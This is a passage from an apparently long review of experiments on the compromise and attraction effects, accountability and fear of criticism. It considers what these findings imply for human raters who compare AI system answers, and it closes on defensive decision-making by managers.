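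The effect was weaker with bar charts than with numbers, and weaker when the rival was placed between the two similar options, where the comparison is harder to see. It also varied by product: with two products that had produced strong effects in earlier research, 20 of the 24 combinations were significant, but with three new products only 11 were. Even a bar chart of ratings is very different from a photograph or a drink. These results are strong evidence that the effect exists where people can read directly that one option beats another, but they provide little evidence about options described in words, where the attempts by Frederick and colleagues failed.

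### Repeating the compromise effect

The evidence for a preference for middle options has held up better. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combined 142 experimental results and found that people choose middle options significantly more often than others. The size of the effect varied with the method by up to three times its average. Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt found in *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* that participants' characteristics made little difference by comparison.

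Researchers also measure the effect in two ways, as an option's gain relative to its original rival or as an absolute gain in its share of all choices. Suppose that 40 in 100 assistants book the £120 hotel and 60 book the £80 one. After the £160 hotel joins the set, 40 still book the £120 hotel, 35 book the £80 one and 25 book the new one. The £120 hotel has gained in relative terms but not in absolute terms. *Where are the context effects?*, which combines 23 papers with 29,538 observations, reports that the attraction and compromise effects are robust in relative terms and weak in absolute terms. Simonson's battery experiment is an exception that shows both gains, because nobody could buy the third battery and so it took no customers from the other two.

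People also choose the middle option when they have no audience to please. UCLA Anderson Review's *Consumers Habitually Seek the Middle Ground* describes an experiment in which nearly 200 people chose baseball tickets, ice cream and binoculars from sets of three. Young adults took the middle option 41% of the time and older people nearly 61%, against the 33% expected by chance. The researchers regard this as a habit that people may drop once they notice it, because it can look like a weakness. That would help explain why Simonson's warning had so little effect, since fear of looking indecisive could hold back students who would otherwise have moved to the middle for safety.

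Which option counts as the middle depends on the other options shown. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies with 9,671 people, in which those with more options to choose from picked objectively more extreme ones. A larger set often has several options near each end, so none of them stands out.

### Later tests of justification

There is much less evidence on whether having to justify a choice strengthens either effect. The best-documented later test is on the attraction effect, and FORRT's replication database describes what happened to it afterwards in the entry *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*. In the second of two experiments, 242 business students imagined choosing a job for themselves or a plant manager for a company. Some read that they would have to write a short essay about their decision, that a graduate student would evaluate it, and that the researchers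 would interview some participants.

Of the students warned that they would have to explain their choices, 76% chose the option that was clearly better than another, compared with 68% of those given no special instructions. That gap could easily be due to chance. It came entirely from the hiring task, where the figures were 82.5% and 65.9%. When students chose a job for themselves, the figures were 70.0% and 70.7%. The warning was again weak, since only about half of the students who received it said they had expected to explain themselves.

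In their essays, 38% of the accountable students pointed out that one option was clearly worse than another, compared with 15% of the students with no instructions. Across all the groups, 52 of the 53 students who pointed this out chose the better of the two. They wrote after choosing, so some may have thought of the argument only when they needed one. A third group, whom the researchers reminded that they might regret their choice, picked the clearly better option only 41% of the time, so it may matter whether people are trying to satisfy someone else or themselves. FORRT lists one attempt to repeat the study, from 2020, and calls it partly successful.

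The main evidence on how accountability changes the compromise effect is still Simonson's pilot and main study, which disagree. The pilot was smaller, and the main study had the weaker warning. I expect accountability to make the middle option slightly more popular at most, and the evidence is compatible with no change. For the clearly better option, two of Simonson's samples show a real increase, and the later experiment points the same way in one task but shows no effect in the other.

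### From calculators to answers

There was no correct choice of calculator in Simonson's study. A student who picked the middle one might get less of what she wanted, but nobody in the class could prove her wrong, so she risked little by choosing it. A rater who chooses Venus over Mercury can be wrong, and a reviewer with a search engine can show it, so accountability might push her towards the correct answer.

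The two situations are more alike when neither the rater nor the reviewer can settle the question. Simonson's graduate students relied on the clearly worse option mostly to break a tie when they had trouble deciding. A rater who has read two long answers about a rare disease and can't tell which is right also needs a tie-breaker, unlike one who has looked up the planets' distances.

These effects can also occur when there is a correct answer. In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood et al. (2013) found the attraction effect when people had to pick the largest of several rectangles, although Frederick and colleagues could not repeat the result with picnickers. Hasan and colleagues describe a reanalysis of a later rectangle experiment, in which the direction of the effect depended on the left-to-right order of the three rectangles. Three of the six orders produced a strong attraction effect,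 two produced a strong effect in the opposite direction, and one produced little or no effect. So an irrelevant comparison can sway people on a question of fact, but not reliably towards the same kind of mistake. Participants in these experiments did not have to justify their answers.

Most raters see only two answers, and both effects usually require at least three options, but the middle-option effect may still occur with two. According to *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004), people treat an option with equal ratings on both attributes as the compromise even when it isn't in the middle of the set. If that carries over to pairs of answers, one that is fairly accurate and fairly readable could look like the safe choice beside one that is very accurate but hard to follow.

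When raters do compare three or more answers, the attraction effect could favour conventional ones because they are more likely to appear more than once. Suppose a system says Venus three times out of four, and a rater sees three of its answers. She will get two Venus answers and one Mercury answer about 42% of the time, and two Mercury answers and one Venus answer about 14% of the time. If one of the Venus answers is a garbled version of the other, she can easily justify choosing the better one, but she has no such argument for the lone Mercury answer. Accountable students used this kind of argument more often. But prose answers differ mostly in quality rather than quantity, so the garbled answer might instead put her off Venus, as the weak grape drink seemed to put people off grape.

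## Experiments that separate giving reasons from fearing criticism

In the two decades after Simonson's classroom warning, he and several colleagues studied the need to explain a choice separately from the fear of criticism, mostly using the same kinds of shopping decisions. Their results suggest that having to explain a choice can make people bolder, while expecting criticism makes them more cautious.

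### Choosing a reason instead of a product

Simonson and Nowlis (2000), in *The role of explanations and need for uniqueness in consumer decision making*, asked buyers to give reasons for decisions such as whether to switch to a brand on sale, pick the middle option, or accept a gamble that could lose them money. Buyers with a high need for uniqueness, the desire to be different from other people, made more unconventional choices when they gave reasons. Simonson and Nowlis think this happens because buyers who have to explain a choice consider which reason they want to give as well as which product they want. A buyer who likes to stand out finds "I took the one in the middle" a dull reason, so she looks for a better one and chooses the product that goes with it.

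A review by Kivetz (1999), *Advances in Research on Mental Accounting and Reason-Based Choice*, describes the same research and gives two further motives. People can show independence and intelligence by giving an unusual reason, and they find it easier to choose something that needs explaining if they have the chance to explain it. For example, the assistant booking a hotel might hesitate over the £160 one if her manager will see only the bill, but if the booking form has a box for comments, she can write that the visitor has a bad knee.

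According to Kivetz, people who had to explain themselves were also less easily swayed by advertising puffery. A rater who has to say what is good about an answer may likewise be harder to impress with a confident tone. But people who have to reason aloud or on paper before choosing may also give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words. In one study Kivetz describes, people compared pairs of portable computers with some of the specifications missing, and 28% preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. They tended to choose the computer that was better on the one feature they could compare directly, because that gave them a ready reason. A rater might similarly prefer an answer with more examples over a more accurate one, because the examples are easy to point out.

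Simonson and Nowlis found that giving reasons had less effect when buyers were told that others might evaluate their choices, what other people in the same situation preferred, or that their earlier decisions had been poor. Rating work can involve all three pressures, since a rater may have a reviewer, a score for how often she agrees with her colleagues, and a record of corrections. Asking her for reasons might make her bolder if her job lacks these pressures, but change little otherwise.

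In *What motivates nonconformity?* (2009), people with a high need for uniqueness conformed less to a majority than other people did. Some raters may therefore keep to their own choices even when they know that most others disagree.

### An audience without a chance to explain

Maimaran and Simonson (2011), in *Multiple Routes to Self- Versus Other-Expression in Consumer Choice*, tested the fear of criticism without giving anyone a chance to explain their choices. They recruited 131 people online, who each made ten choices. The researchers warned some of them that their choices "might be used to illustrate effective or ineffective decisions" in future studies, and repeated the warning after each problem.

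People who had read the warning chose an extreme option over the middle one 35.2% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the others. They were also less likely to choose a risky gamble (28.7% against 40%), a treat over something useful (18.7% against 30.1%) or an expensive, high-quality product over a cheaper one (32.4% against 43.6%). When one option had clear strengths and weaknesses and another was average in every way, 12.1% of those who had read the warning chose the uneven one, compared with 21.2% of those who expected no evaluation.

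Each of these five results is close to the usual threshold for significance. The analysis also pooled each person's two choices of the same kind, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The results are still more convincing together than separately, because all five drops are between 9 and 12 points.

Maimaran and Simonson found a much larger effect on middle options than Simonson did in his main study with students. Many of those students doubted his warning, which also mentioned having to justify their choices. Maimaran and Simonson's participants saw the warning repeatedly and had no opportunity to justify anything. Either difference could explain the larger effect.

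Maimaran and Simonson also gave everyone a 32-item questionnaire on the need for uniqueness. It predicted whether people chose extreme options over middle ones, but it predicted none of the other four kinds of choice. People with high scores responded to the warning much as others did. Maimaran and Simonson cite an earlier review in which the same questionnaire predicted choices in only two of seven studies. A rating firm would probably achieve more by changing how it reviews raters than by trying to hire nonconformists.

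### Which reasons come to mind

Giving reasons can move some people towards the middle option and others away from it. In *Reasons as Carriers of Culture*, Morris, Simonson and Briley (2000) found no difference in how often Hong Kong Chinese and North American participants chose middle products until they asked participants to explain their choices. The Hong Kong participants then became more likely to choose the middle, and the North Americans less likely. The researchers found a similar pattern between Japanese and North American participants, and between Asian-Americans and European-Americans.

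The kinds of reasons participants wrote down statistically accounted for the difference in their choices. Morris and colleagues think that asking people for reasons brings to mind principles they have learned, and that principles recommending compromise are more prominent in East Asia. In two further studies, Hong Kong participants gave higher ratings than Americans did to proverbs and other people's reasons that favoured compromise.

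*The compromise effect or, cross-cultural psychology is messy*, a post on the website Cognition and Culture, offers one explanation for these studies. In its account, justifying a choice on paper prompts people to reason, and the result depends on which reasons they find persuasive. Facing an audience prompts them to manage the impression they make, which pulls nearly everyone towards the middle option. The post's main evidence for the audience effect is Simonson's classroom warning, which gave mixed results, but Maimaran and Simonson's later experiment supports the same explanation.

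Rating firms recruit in many countries, so asking raters for reasons could make some bolder and others more conventional. A firm that tested this in one country could draw the wrong conclusion about its raters elsewhere.

### Easy to criticise, almost as easy to defend

Kramer, Maimaran and Simonson (2012), in *Asymmetric option effects on ease of choice criticism and defense*, suggest why criticism and justification have different effects. Someone defending her own choice can appeal to her tastes and circumstances. A critic doesn't know these and must rely on general rules, such as playing safe, avoiding extremes and buying necessities first. These rules count against unconventional choices far more often than conventional ones. Unconventional options should therefore be much easier to criticise than conventional ones, but not much harder to defend.

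Kramer and colleagues treat middle options, safe bets and useful purchases as conventional. The middle option can differ from the conventional one, as in the office that always books the £80 hotel. But in a pilot test of two choices that each had a middle option, 74% and 60% of respondents guessed that most people had picked the middle option.

In the first study, 49 students rated either how easy it would be to criticise another student's choice or how easy it would be to defend their own against criticism. On a ten-point scale, they rated extreme options at 5.89 for ease of criticism and middle options at 4.17. For ease of defence, they rated extreme options at 6.89 and middle options at 7.34, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second study, with 116 students, addressed the objection that people may find it easier to speak about their own choices than about someone else's.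 The pattern was the same when students judged how easily another student could criticise or defend a third person's choice.

Unconventional choices seem slightly harder to defend than conventional ones, and much easier to criticise. In all four comparisons between middle and extreme options, the extreme option was harder to defend, by 0.35 to 0.57 points. None of these differences was significant on its own, but the samples were small. In the largest study, with 195 people, gambles and treats were each about 0.7 points harder to defend than their conventional alternatives, and both differences were significant. They were also about two points easier to criticise.

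The 195 people in that study had to write the best argument they could think of, then rate how easy that had been. One problem offered $30 for certain or a 10% chance of $750. Critics of the gamble wrote 59 arguments based on norms and 32 based on taste, while critics of the certain $30 wrote 19 based on norms and 56 based on taste. Defenders of both options relied mostly on taste, with 75 such arguments for the gamble and 77 for the $30, compared with eight and seven based on norms. Across all five problems, critics said 71 times that they couldn't or wouldn't criticise the conventional option. One wrote, "In this economy, I can't criticize someone who needs groceries." They said the same of the unconventional option 22 times.

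The gamble was worth $75 on average, compared with a certain payment of $30. A cautious person can reasonably prefer the $30, but one critic warned that "the law of averages says you'll end up with nothing", which is wrong about the average. A reviewer could be just as confident in a bad argument against an unusual answer.

Kramer and colleagues then tried giving critics some of the information they lacked. They asked 55 students how easily other students could criticise various choices, and had some of them first list three reasons why a person might have made each choice. Students who did not list reasons rated extreme options 1.83 points easier to criticise than middle ones, compared with 0.73 points for those who did. The gaps also shrank for gambles and treats, but only the result for treats was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

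This suggests that a written reason could protect a rater from criticism as well as expose her to it. A reviewer who sees only that she preferred Mercury to Venus has to judge her choice by the general rule that popular answers are usually right. If he also reads why she preferred it, or has to think of a reason himself, he may judge the two answers more evenly. Her reasons help only if he reads them before forming an opinion.

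### What happens to the choices

The last study in the series, with 141 students, tested whether thinking about criticism or defence changes what people choose. One group only made a choice. Before choosing, a second group rated how easily they could defend choosing each option, and a third rated how easily they could criticise another student for choosing it. The table shows how many in each group picked the conventional option.

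| Conventional option | Simply chose | After judging defence | After judging criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-sized barbecue grill | 70% | 49% | 81% |
| $30 for certain instead of a gamble | 72% | 51% | 77% |
| Grocery voucher instead of restaurant voucher | 65% | 43% | 69% |

Judging defence reduced the conventional option's share by 21 or 22 percentage points in every problem, and each drop was barely significant. Judging criticism raised it by four to 11 points, and none of the increases was significant. Kramer and colleagues suggest that the conventional option was already too popular to gain much. But 30% of the students who simply chose had not taken the middle grill, and a simpler explanation for the lack of significance is that the groups had fewer than 50 people. The 11-point rise for the grill is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a small fall to a rise of nearly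 30 points.

Two of the same researchers had already described a rival explanation for the effect of judging defence. *Effect Propensity*, by Simonson, Kramer and Young, divides people facing two options into those who strongly prefer one, those who strongly prefer the other, and "switchers" who could choose either. In ordinary conditions most switchers favour the same option, so almost any interruption can move more people away from that option than towards it. Simonson and colleagues found that a large majority of unrelated experimental treatments increased the share of risky and expensive options. Perhaps judging defence simply disturbed the students' usual habits.

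An interruption alone would need a very large effect to produce the grill result. If it made switchers choose at random, at least 42 in every 100 students would have to be switchers for the middle option's share to fall from 70% to 49%. An interruption also can't explain why the share didn't fall among students who judged criticism, since they were interrupted in much the same way. The gap between the two groups (49% and 81%) is very unlikely to be due to chance and is the study's best evidence that the content of the question mattered.

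Kramer and colleagues also found that students' ratings of ease largely accounted for the difference between these two groups. This is weaker evidence, since a student who already wanted the large grill would probably also have found it easier to defend.

Making raters justify themselves could therefore have opposite effects, depending on how a firm did it. If raters behaved like these shoppers, asking for reasons that nobody reads would lead at least some of them to make more unusual choices, while checking ratings without asking for reasons would lead to more conventional ones. A firm that did both would probably lose much of the benefit of asking for reasons, because being evaluated was one of the conditions that limited the effect in Simonson and Nowlis's experiments.

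The timing of the reasons may matter too. Kramer and colleagues argue that thinking of reasons for options before choosing makes unconventional choices less likely, while thinking about how to defend a choice already made makes them more likely. That is hard to reconcile with Simonson and Nowlis, whose buyers became less conventional when asked for reasons, unless the earlier evidence for caution came mainly from people who also feared criticism. Simonson co-wrote all of the experimental papers in this line of work, and most of the samples were small, so other researchers need to repeat the experiments before a rating firm relies on them.

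### When taste is no defence

People in these experiments could defend almost any choice as a matter of taste. Someone who preferred a foot massage to school supplies wrote, "My boyfriend hates feet so I'll take the massage", and no critic could prove her wrong. A rater comparing two birthday poems is in a similar position. But she can't defend calling a proof correct by saying that she likes it, because a reviewer can check whether each step follows from the one before.

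Kramer and colleagues expected the difference between criticism and defence to disappear in some situations, and suggested testing this. They predicted that critics and defenders would both appeal to taste when the choice is between yogurt flavours, where no option is the proper one, and that both would appeal to a norm when it favours one option and people know nothing else about the choice. Their example of the second situation is a choice between obscure car parts, only one of which is environmentally friendly. Hardly anyone has personal tastes in such parts, so defenders would have no taste to cite instead of the norm.

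Factual questions are more like the car parts than the yogurt, except that evidence can settle them. A rater who can show that Mercury is right has little to fear from giving reasons or being reviewed, but one who only suspects it cannot defend the choice with proof or as a matter of taste.

Suppose a rater who once worked as a nurse is comparing two answers about a rare disease. They disagree on whether the standard treatment is safe for patients with a weak heart, and she has a feeling that the answer warning against it is right. That feeling would be reason enough to choose a product in a shop, but here the reviewer will want a source. If she can't find one, the easiest thing to write is that the other answer follows standard practice. Having to give reasons made shoppers bolder, but it could make her more conventional, and the fear of criticism would push her the same way. This is an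 inference, since none of the experiments asked people to judge whether an answer was true.

Some evidence from question answering suggests that a rater defending an unusual answer would have a harder job than a reviewer criticising it. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions, with and without arguments written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Arguments against an answer lowered its average rating in 69% of cases for one set of questions and 33% for the other. Arguments in favour raised the rating in only 28% and 30% of cases, and lowered it almost as often. Answers that already looked plausible had little room to rise, which may account for part of the gap. But if reviewers react the same way, an objection to Mercury will move them more than a defence of it.

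Raters can also appeal to the guidelines their employers write. Wang and colleagues sorted the HelpSteer3 justifications by keyword and found that raters comparing answers about code mentioned complexity more often than other raters did. They think this is because the guidelines for that work emphasised readable code. If raters do defend their choices by citing their guidelines, a developer could add a rule that a surprising answer with good evidence beats a familiar one without any. The rater who chose Mercury could then cite that rule, and a reviewer who marked her down for choosing an unfamiliar answer would be breaking it.

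## Judgement experiments: moderation, caution and fitting in with the audience

Rating an answer is a judgement, so it has more in common with giving an opinion or making a prediction than with choosing a product. Psychologists have often tested how accountability changes judgements, and a systematic review by Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) included 266 accountability experiments of all kinds. Three by Philip Tetlock and his co-authors are the most relevant to raters, because they tested whether accountable people fit in with their audience, take moderate positions or avoid change.

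### Moving towards a known audience

Tetlock and colleagues tested his three ways of coping on 325 people. They asked for opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants answered confidentially. The rest expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a tape-recorded conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this partner, while others had learned that the partner was liberal on all four issues or conservative on all four.

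Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts about the issues before rating the policies, and the other half rated first. All of them knew from the start whether they would have to justify their ratings. The table shows how liberal the ratings and how complex the written thoughts were, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Expected partner | Liberal rating, wrote first | Liberal rating, rated first | Complexity, wrote first | Complexity, rated first |
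|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote first, those who expected a liberal partner gave ratings about 0.7 points more liberal than those who answered in confidence, and those who expected a conservative partner gave ratings about 0.4 points more conservative. Most participants leaned liberal, so the second group moved towards a view unpopular among their peers. Accountable people seem to follow what their audience wants even when it is unconventional, so a rater whose reviewer liked surprising answers might learn to reward them.

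People who rated first did not shift significantly. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the shift to be almost automatic, whether or not people had time to think. They concluded that people shifted because they spent the time imagining how their partner saw the issues. HelpSteer3 raters also choose a grade before they write, which might protect them from this shift. But they read two answers first and may spend a while checking facts, so they have time to think about the reviewer.

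In a Virginia Tech thesis, *The social context of accountability*, 191 women did a task closer to the rater's job, rating how well an interviewer had performed. Some expected a supervisor to give them feedback on how they justified their ratings, and some expected a reward for ratings close to the true scores. Half were also told that the supervisor had already given the interviewer a low rating. Those who were accountable and knew the supervisor's opinion gave lower and less accurate ratings than the others.

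The pull to agree with the audience may be weaker in commercial rating work. The women knew what the supervisor thought of the performance they were rating, whereas a commercial rater usually has to guess what her reviewer will think of a new pair of answers. She can guess well only if his past corrections follow a pattern.

### Thinking harder before, digging in afterwards

The complexity scores in the table measure how many sides of an issue people considered and whether they connected them. Someone who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric scored 1. Someone who thought some crimes deserve it, but worried about executing an innocent person, scored 3. People who wrote first for a partner with unknown views scored 2.05, compared with 1.56 for those with no partner. So not knowing the audience's views made people more likely to consider a second side, though most still wrote fairly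 simple thoughts.

The effect reversed when people had already rated the policies. Those who expected to defend their ratings to a partner wrote simpler thoughts than those who didn't, with complexity scores of 1.32 to 1.47 compared with 1.64. Rating first did not cause this by itself, because people who rated first in confidence wrote thoughts about as complex as those who wrote first. People became one-sided only when they had both taken a position and expected to defend it. By this reasoning, a developer can learn little from a HelpSteer3 justification about whether the rater considered the other answer, at least if the rater expects someone to read it.

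A rating firm might therefore ask raters to write their reasons before choosing a grade. But in the table, writing first was also the condition in which people conformed to partners whose views they knew. Asking for reasons first should help a rater who doesn't know what her reviewer wants, but it could make a rater who does know more likely to agree with the reviewer.

More complex thoughts are also not necessarily better. The death penalty question has no correct answer to check them against, and qualifications raise the complexity score. Tetlock told Beck that he scores a president's rhetoric as more complex when it is full of words such as "however", "although" and "but". Some of the extra complexity people showed when they did not know their audience's views may have been hedging.

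There was little sign, though, that people moved to the middle of the scale to avoid disagreement. People who wrote first for an unknown partner gave an average rating of 4.68, compared with 4.80 for confidential ratings, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. But the averages could hide such a shift if people at both ends had moved inwards.

### Predictions pulled towards the average

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, found a case where accountability did make judgements more moderate. They asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. They told the students to predict 3.0, their university's average, if they had no useful information. Some students also learned facts that nearly all the students in an earlier test had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that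 Robert was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for more than two months.

Useless facts moved students' predictions closer to the average, especially when the students expected to discuss their impressions in a taped interview. Students who answered confidentially made predictions 0.58 points from the average when they knew only Robert's study hours, and 0.32 points from it when they also had the useless facts. For students who expected the interview, the distance fell from 0.62 to 0.11. These accountable students predicted about 3.6 for a hard-working Robert when they knew only his study hours, and about 3.1 when they had also heard about his tennis.

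The accountable students seem to have read too much into the evidence. One decided that Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another thought his cheerfulness showed he was superficial, and a third thought that playing tennis showed he had plenty of energy. Their written impressions were more complex than those of the other students, and students who wrote more complex impressions tended to make more moderate predictions. Extra thought can help people see a second side of an argument, but it can also lead them to see one where none exists.

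Tetlock and Boettger's results don't support the simpler explanation that accountable people avoid any extreme prediction because it is hard to defend. When the students knew only the study hours, accountability made no difference. When they also learned that a hard-working Robert found his courses fascinating and loved intellectual activities, or that a lazy one found them boring and wanted a relaxed life, the accountable students made slightly more extreme predictions than the others (0.78 points from the average against 0.67). The same students also judged how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser, on a scale from 1 to 11, and the results followed the same pattern. When there were several good reasons for an extreme prediction, the accountable students' predictions were 3.65 points from the middle and the others' were 2.65.

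The moderate predictions were not necessarily wrong. The researchers did not compare them with any real student's grades, and study hours are an imperfect guide, so 3.1 could be a more sensible guess than 3.6. The mistake was letting tennis affect the prediction. Tetlock and Boettger also point out that people normally expect whatever they are told to be relevant. Students preparing for an interview could reasonably have assumed that the researchers wanted them to use everything. The estimates are rough because each condition had only ten students.

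### Giving a moderate judgement and rewarding one

A prediction of 3.1 resembles a hedged answer in that both stay close to what someone would say without any information, and both limit how wrong the speaker can be. If Robert's true average is between 2.0 and 4.0, a guess of 3.1 can be wrong by at most 1.1, while a guess of 3.6 could be wrong by 1.6. An AI system's answer that a treatment "may help some patients" is safe in the same way.

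But the students made their own predictions, whereas a rater chooses between answers somebody else wrote. Someone who would cautiously predict 3.1 might still prefer to read a confident answer, or she might prefer a hedged one because a reviewer can less easily prove it wrong. These experiments don't show which is more likely. A rater's closest equivalent to a prediction is the grade she gives, which she could moderate by choosing "slightly better" more often.

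This moderation alone doesn't change which answer she prefers. If she is 80% sure that Mercury is right and the thought of a review lowers that to 60%, she still thinks Mercury is more likely than Venus. Moderation can change her choice if she also expects more blame for a wrong unusual answer than for a wrong conventional one. If the blame is twice as great, then by the earlier blame calculation she should choose Mercury only if she is more than 67% sure of it, so she would choose it at 80% but not at 60%. A rater whose confidence in Venus fell from 80% to 60% would still choose Venus. Moderation and unequal blame together would therefore favour the conventional answer.

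Useless detail could have the same effect. Suppose the Mercury answer gives the average distances, which settle the question, and then adds that Mercury has many craters and is named after a Roman god. If an accountable rater treats the craters as evidence, she may become less sure of the answer than if it had given only the distances. This is a guess based on the Robert experiment, and padding could harm a conventional answer too. But if the answer gives several independent reasons, accountability might make her more confident in it, as it did when the students had several good reasons for a prediction.

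### Avoiding change that would hurt someone

In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked people whether a drug was acceptable for the US market, a decision in which either choice could cost lives. They varied the drug's benefits, its risk of side effects, whether it was already on sale and whether people felt accountable for the decision. People were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable. If a drug that was not on sale had a moderate or high risk, accountable people were also especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more lives than it cost.

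Suppose a drug would save 300 people a year and kill 50 through side effects. If an official approves it, 50 families can blame her. If she refuses, the 300 die of the disease, and few people will connect her with their deaths. But if the drug is already on sale, withdrawing it makes her responsible for the 300. Tetlock and Boettger think that loss aversion (disliking losses more than liking equal gains) and accountable people's wish to avoid blame reinforce each other here. They hesitate to call the result a bias, because a choice that looks irrational in one ethical framework can look reasonable in another.

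The accountable participants thought about the risky new drugs in more complex ways than the others, but were still more likely to put off the decision. So more complex thinking doesn't guarantee a decision that saves more lives.

More recent evidence also links accountability to caution. In *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues (2022) gave 73 Jewish-Israeli students eight descriptions of possible terrorist attacks, most of them ambiguous, and asked whether someone should shoot the suspect. Students who expected an interviewer to ask for their reasons chose to shoot in about one fewer case than students who answered anonymously. On the researchers' main measure of caution, the difference was only marginally significant. The difference came from students who expected to feel little shame if civilians were hurt. Those who expected to feel a lot were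 cautious whether or not anyone would question them. This fits the idea that fear of blame matters less to people already guided by their conscience.

Both experiments are about decisions that can hurt people, but few ratings can. The results are most relevant to questions about medicine, law or money, where one answer may recommend a change. For example, a user might ask whether his father should switch from a familiar blood-pressure drug to a newer one that works better for most people but harms a few. A rater may find it easier to defend an answer that recommends staying on the old drug and asking a doctor. That answer keeps things as they are and leaves the decision to someone else, much as the accountable participants did. But the rater is one of several and does not treat the father, so she probably feels less responsible than someone deciding whether to approve a drug.

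A rater can also avoid responsibility for the choice by declaring that neither answer is valid. If accountable raters did this more often when a question worried them, developers would get less usable data on the questions where a mistake could do the most harm.

### When an audience improves judgement

Accountability has also helped people judge better. In earlier experiments that Tetlock and Boettger summarise, people who expected to justify their views remembered the evidence in a legal case better, and their first impressions no longer overly influenced their verdicts. In another experiment, accountable people predicted more accurately how others had answered a personality test, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues found that people who had to explain and defend the grades they gave their own essays graded themselves less generously.

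These results should favour a correct but unusual answer, because raters will usually lean towards the familiar one at first. But the thesis experiment is a reason not to rely on this. The theory predicted that accountable raters who did not know the supervisor's opinion would think in more complex ways and rate more accurately, and they did neither.

According to Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review in *Psychological Bulletin*, people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. Their audience should have unknown views, care about accuracy, be more interested in how they reached their judgement than in a particular result, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* adds that people must be able to pay enough attention to how they are deciding.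 A rater with a daily quota of comparisons may be unable to do this.

Most raters probably meet the first and last of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. They know from their first day that someone may review their work, and an employer has a right to do so. Whether the reviewer is well informed depends on the question, since someone who is good at judging code may know nothing about planets. Whether raters meet the remaining conditions depends on how the firm runs its reviews.

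A new rater doesn't know her reviewer's views, but she gradually learns them from guidelines and corrections. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) criticise the laboratory research because most experimenters kept participants from knowing what the evaluator considered good reasoning, whereas real organisations usually tell people. They warn that people who are told may conform to the standard procedures even when these are poor. Conforming isn't always harmful to raters' work, because a rater who conforms will try to pick the correct answer if the guidelines put correctness first and reviewers apply them that way.

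If the reviewer instead has 200 ratings to check in an afternoon, he might read the reasons and ask whether they support the grade, or look only at ratings that differ from those of the other raters. If he reads the reasons, a rater who chose Mercury and gave the average distances should do well. If he looks only at the ratings that differ, her choice will draw his attention, and the best way to avoid that is to guess what the others will say. The HelpSteer3 rules allow both approaches, because raters write reasons and the researchers drop the ratings that agree least with the others.

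Reviewing people's reasoning has its own problems. Patil and colleagues cite a study in which people who had to justify how they decided became more prone to the attraction effect. They also suggest that such reviews may have looked good in experiments partly because participants usually expected an interviewer to ask about their reasoning, which may have made them feel valued, while participants judged on results often got no chance to explain. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on managing intelligence analysts, worry that reviews of reasoning can become a ritual in which analysts concentrate on looking rigorous. They also warn that analysts judged on results instead may all make the same safe forecast, because they can't all be fired.

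A third possibility is to check whether the rater was right. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested this in a ten-month tournament in which 1,850 people estimated the chances of political events. They randomly assigned people to be judged on their reasoning, on their accuracy or on both. On an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, the average forecasts of the group judged on reasoning scored 0.33, compared with 0.28 for the group judged on accuracy and 0.30 for the group judged on both. A group with no accountability scored 0.41, but the researchers did not assign people to it randomly, so that comparison is weaker. People judged on their reasoning were less accurate, but they wrote explanations that were more useful to other forecasters.

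This scoring rule also penalises unnecessary hedging. Someone who is rightly 90% sure of an event has an expected error score of 0.18 if she says so, and 0.36 if she says 60% to be safe. A firm could score raters in a similar way by mixing in questions with known answers, provided the familiar answer was wrong on enough of them.

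## Studies of professionals who answer for their decisions

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or web users, who risked at most an awkward conversation. A manager who makes an unpopular decision can lose a promotion, and a doctor can face a lawsuit. If fear of blame makes people choose the safe option, the effect should be clear among professionals. But professionals may also choose the usual option because they have learned from experience that it works.

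### Managers who admit to choosing second best

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.* ("cover your ass"), surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They told the managers that a decision is defensive if the person making it chooses an option that protects them from later trouble over the one that is best for the organisation. They then asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component". The average was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half were defensive.

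The question addresses the innocent explanation directly, because a manager who thought the usual option was also the best should answer zero. But it relies on memory, and a manager whose decision went badly may now remember doubting it. "A defensive component" is also looser than the definition, so a manager might count a decision in which she chose the best option and was glad that it protected her too. When asked for examples, 386 managers gave one, but 88 of these had nothing to do with defensive decisions, so some of the other managers may also have misunderstood the question.

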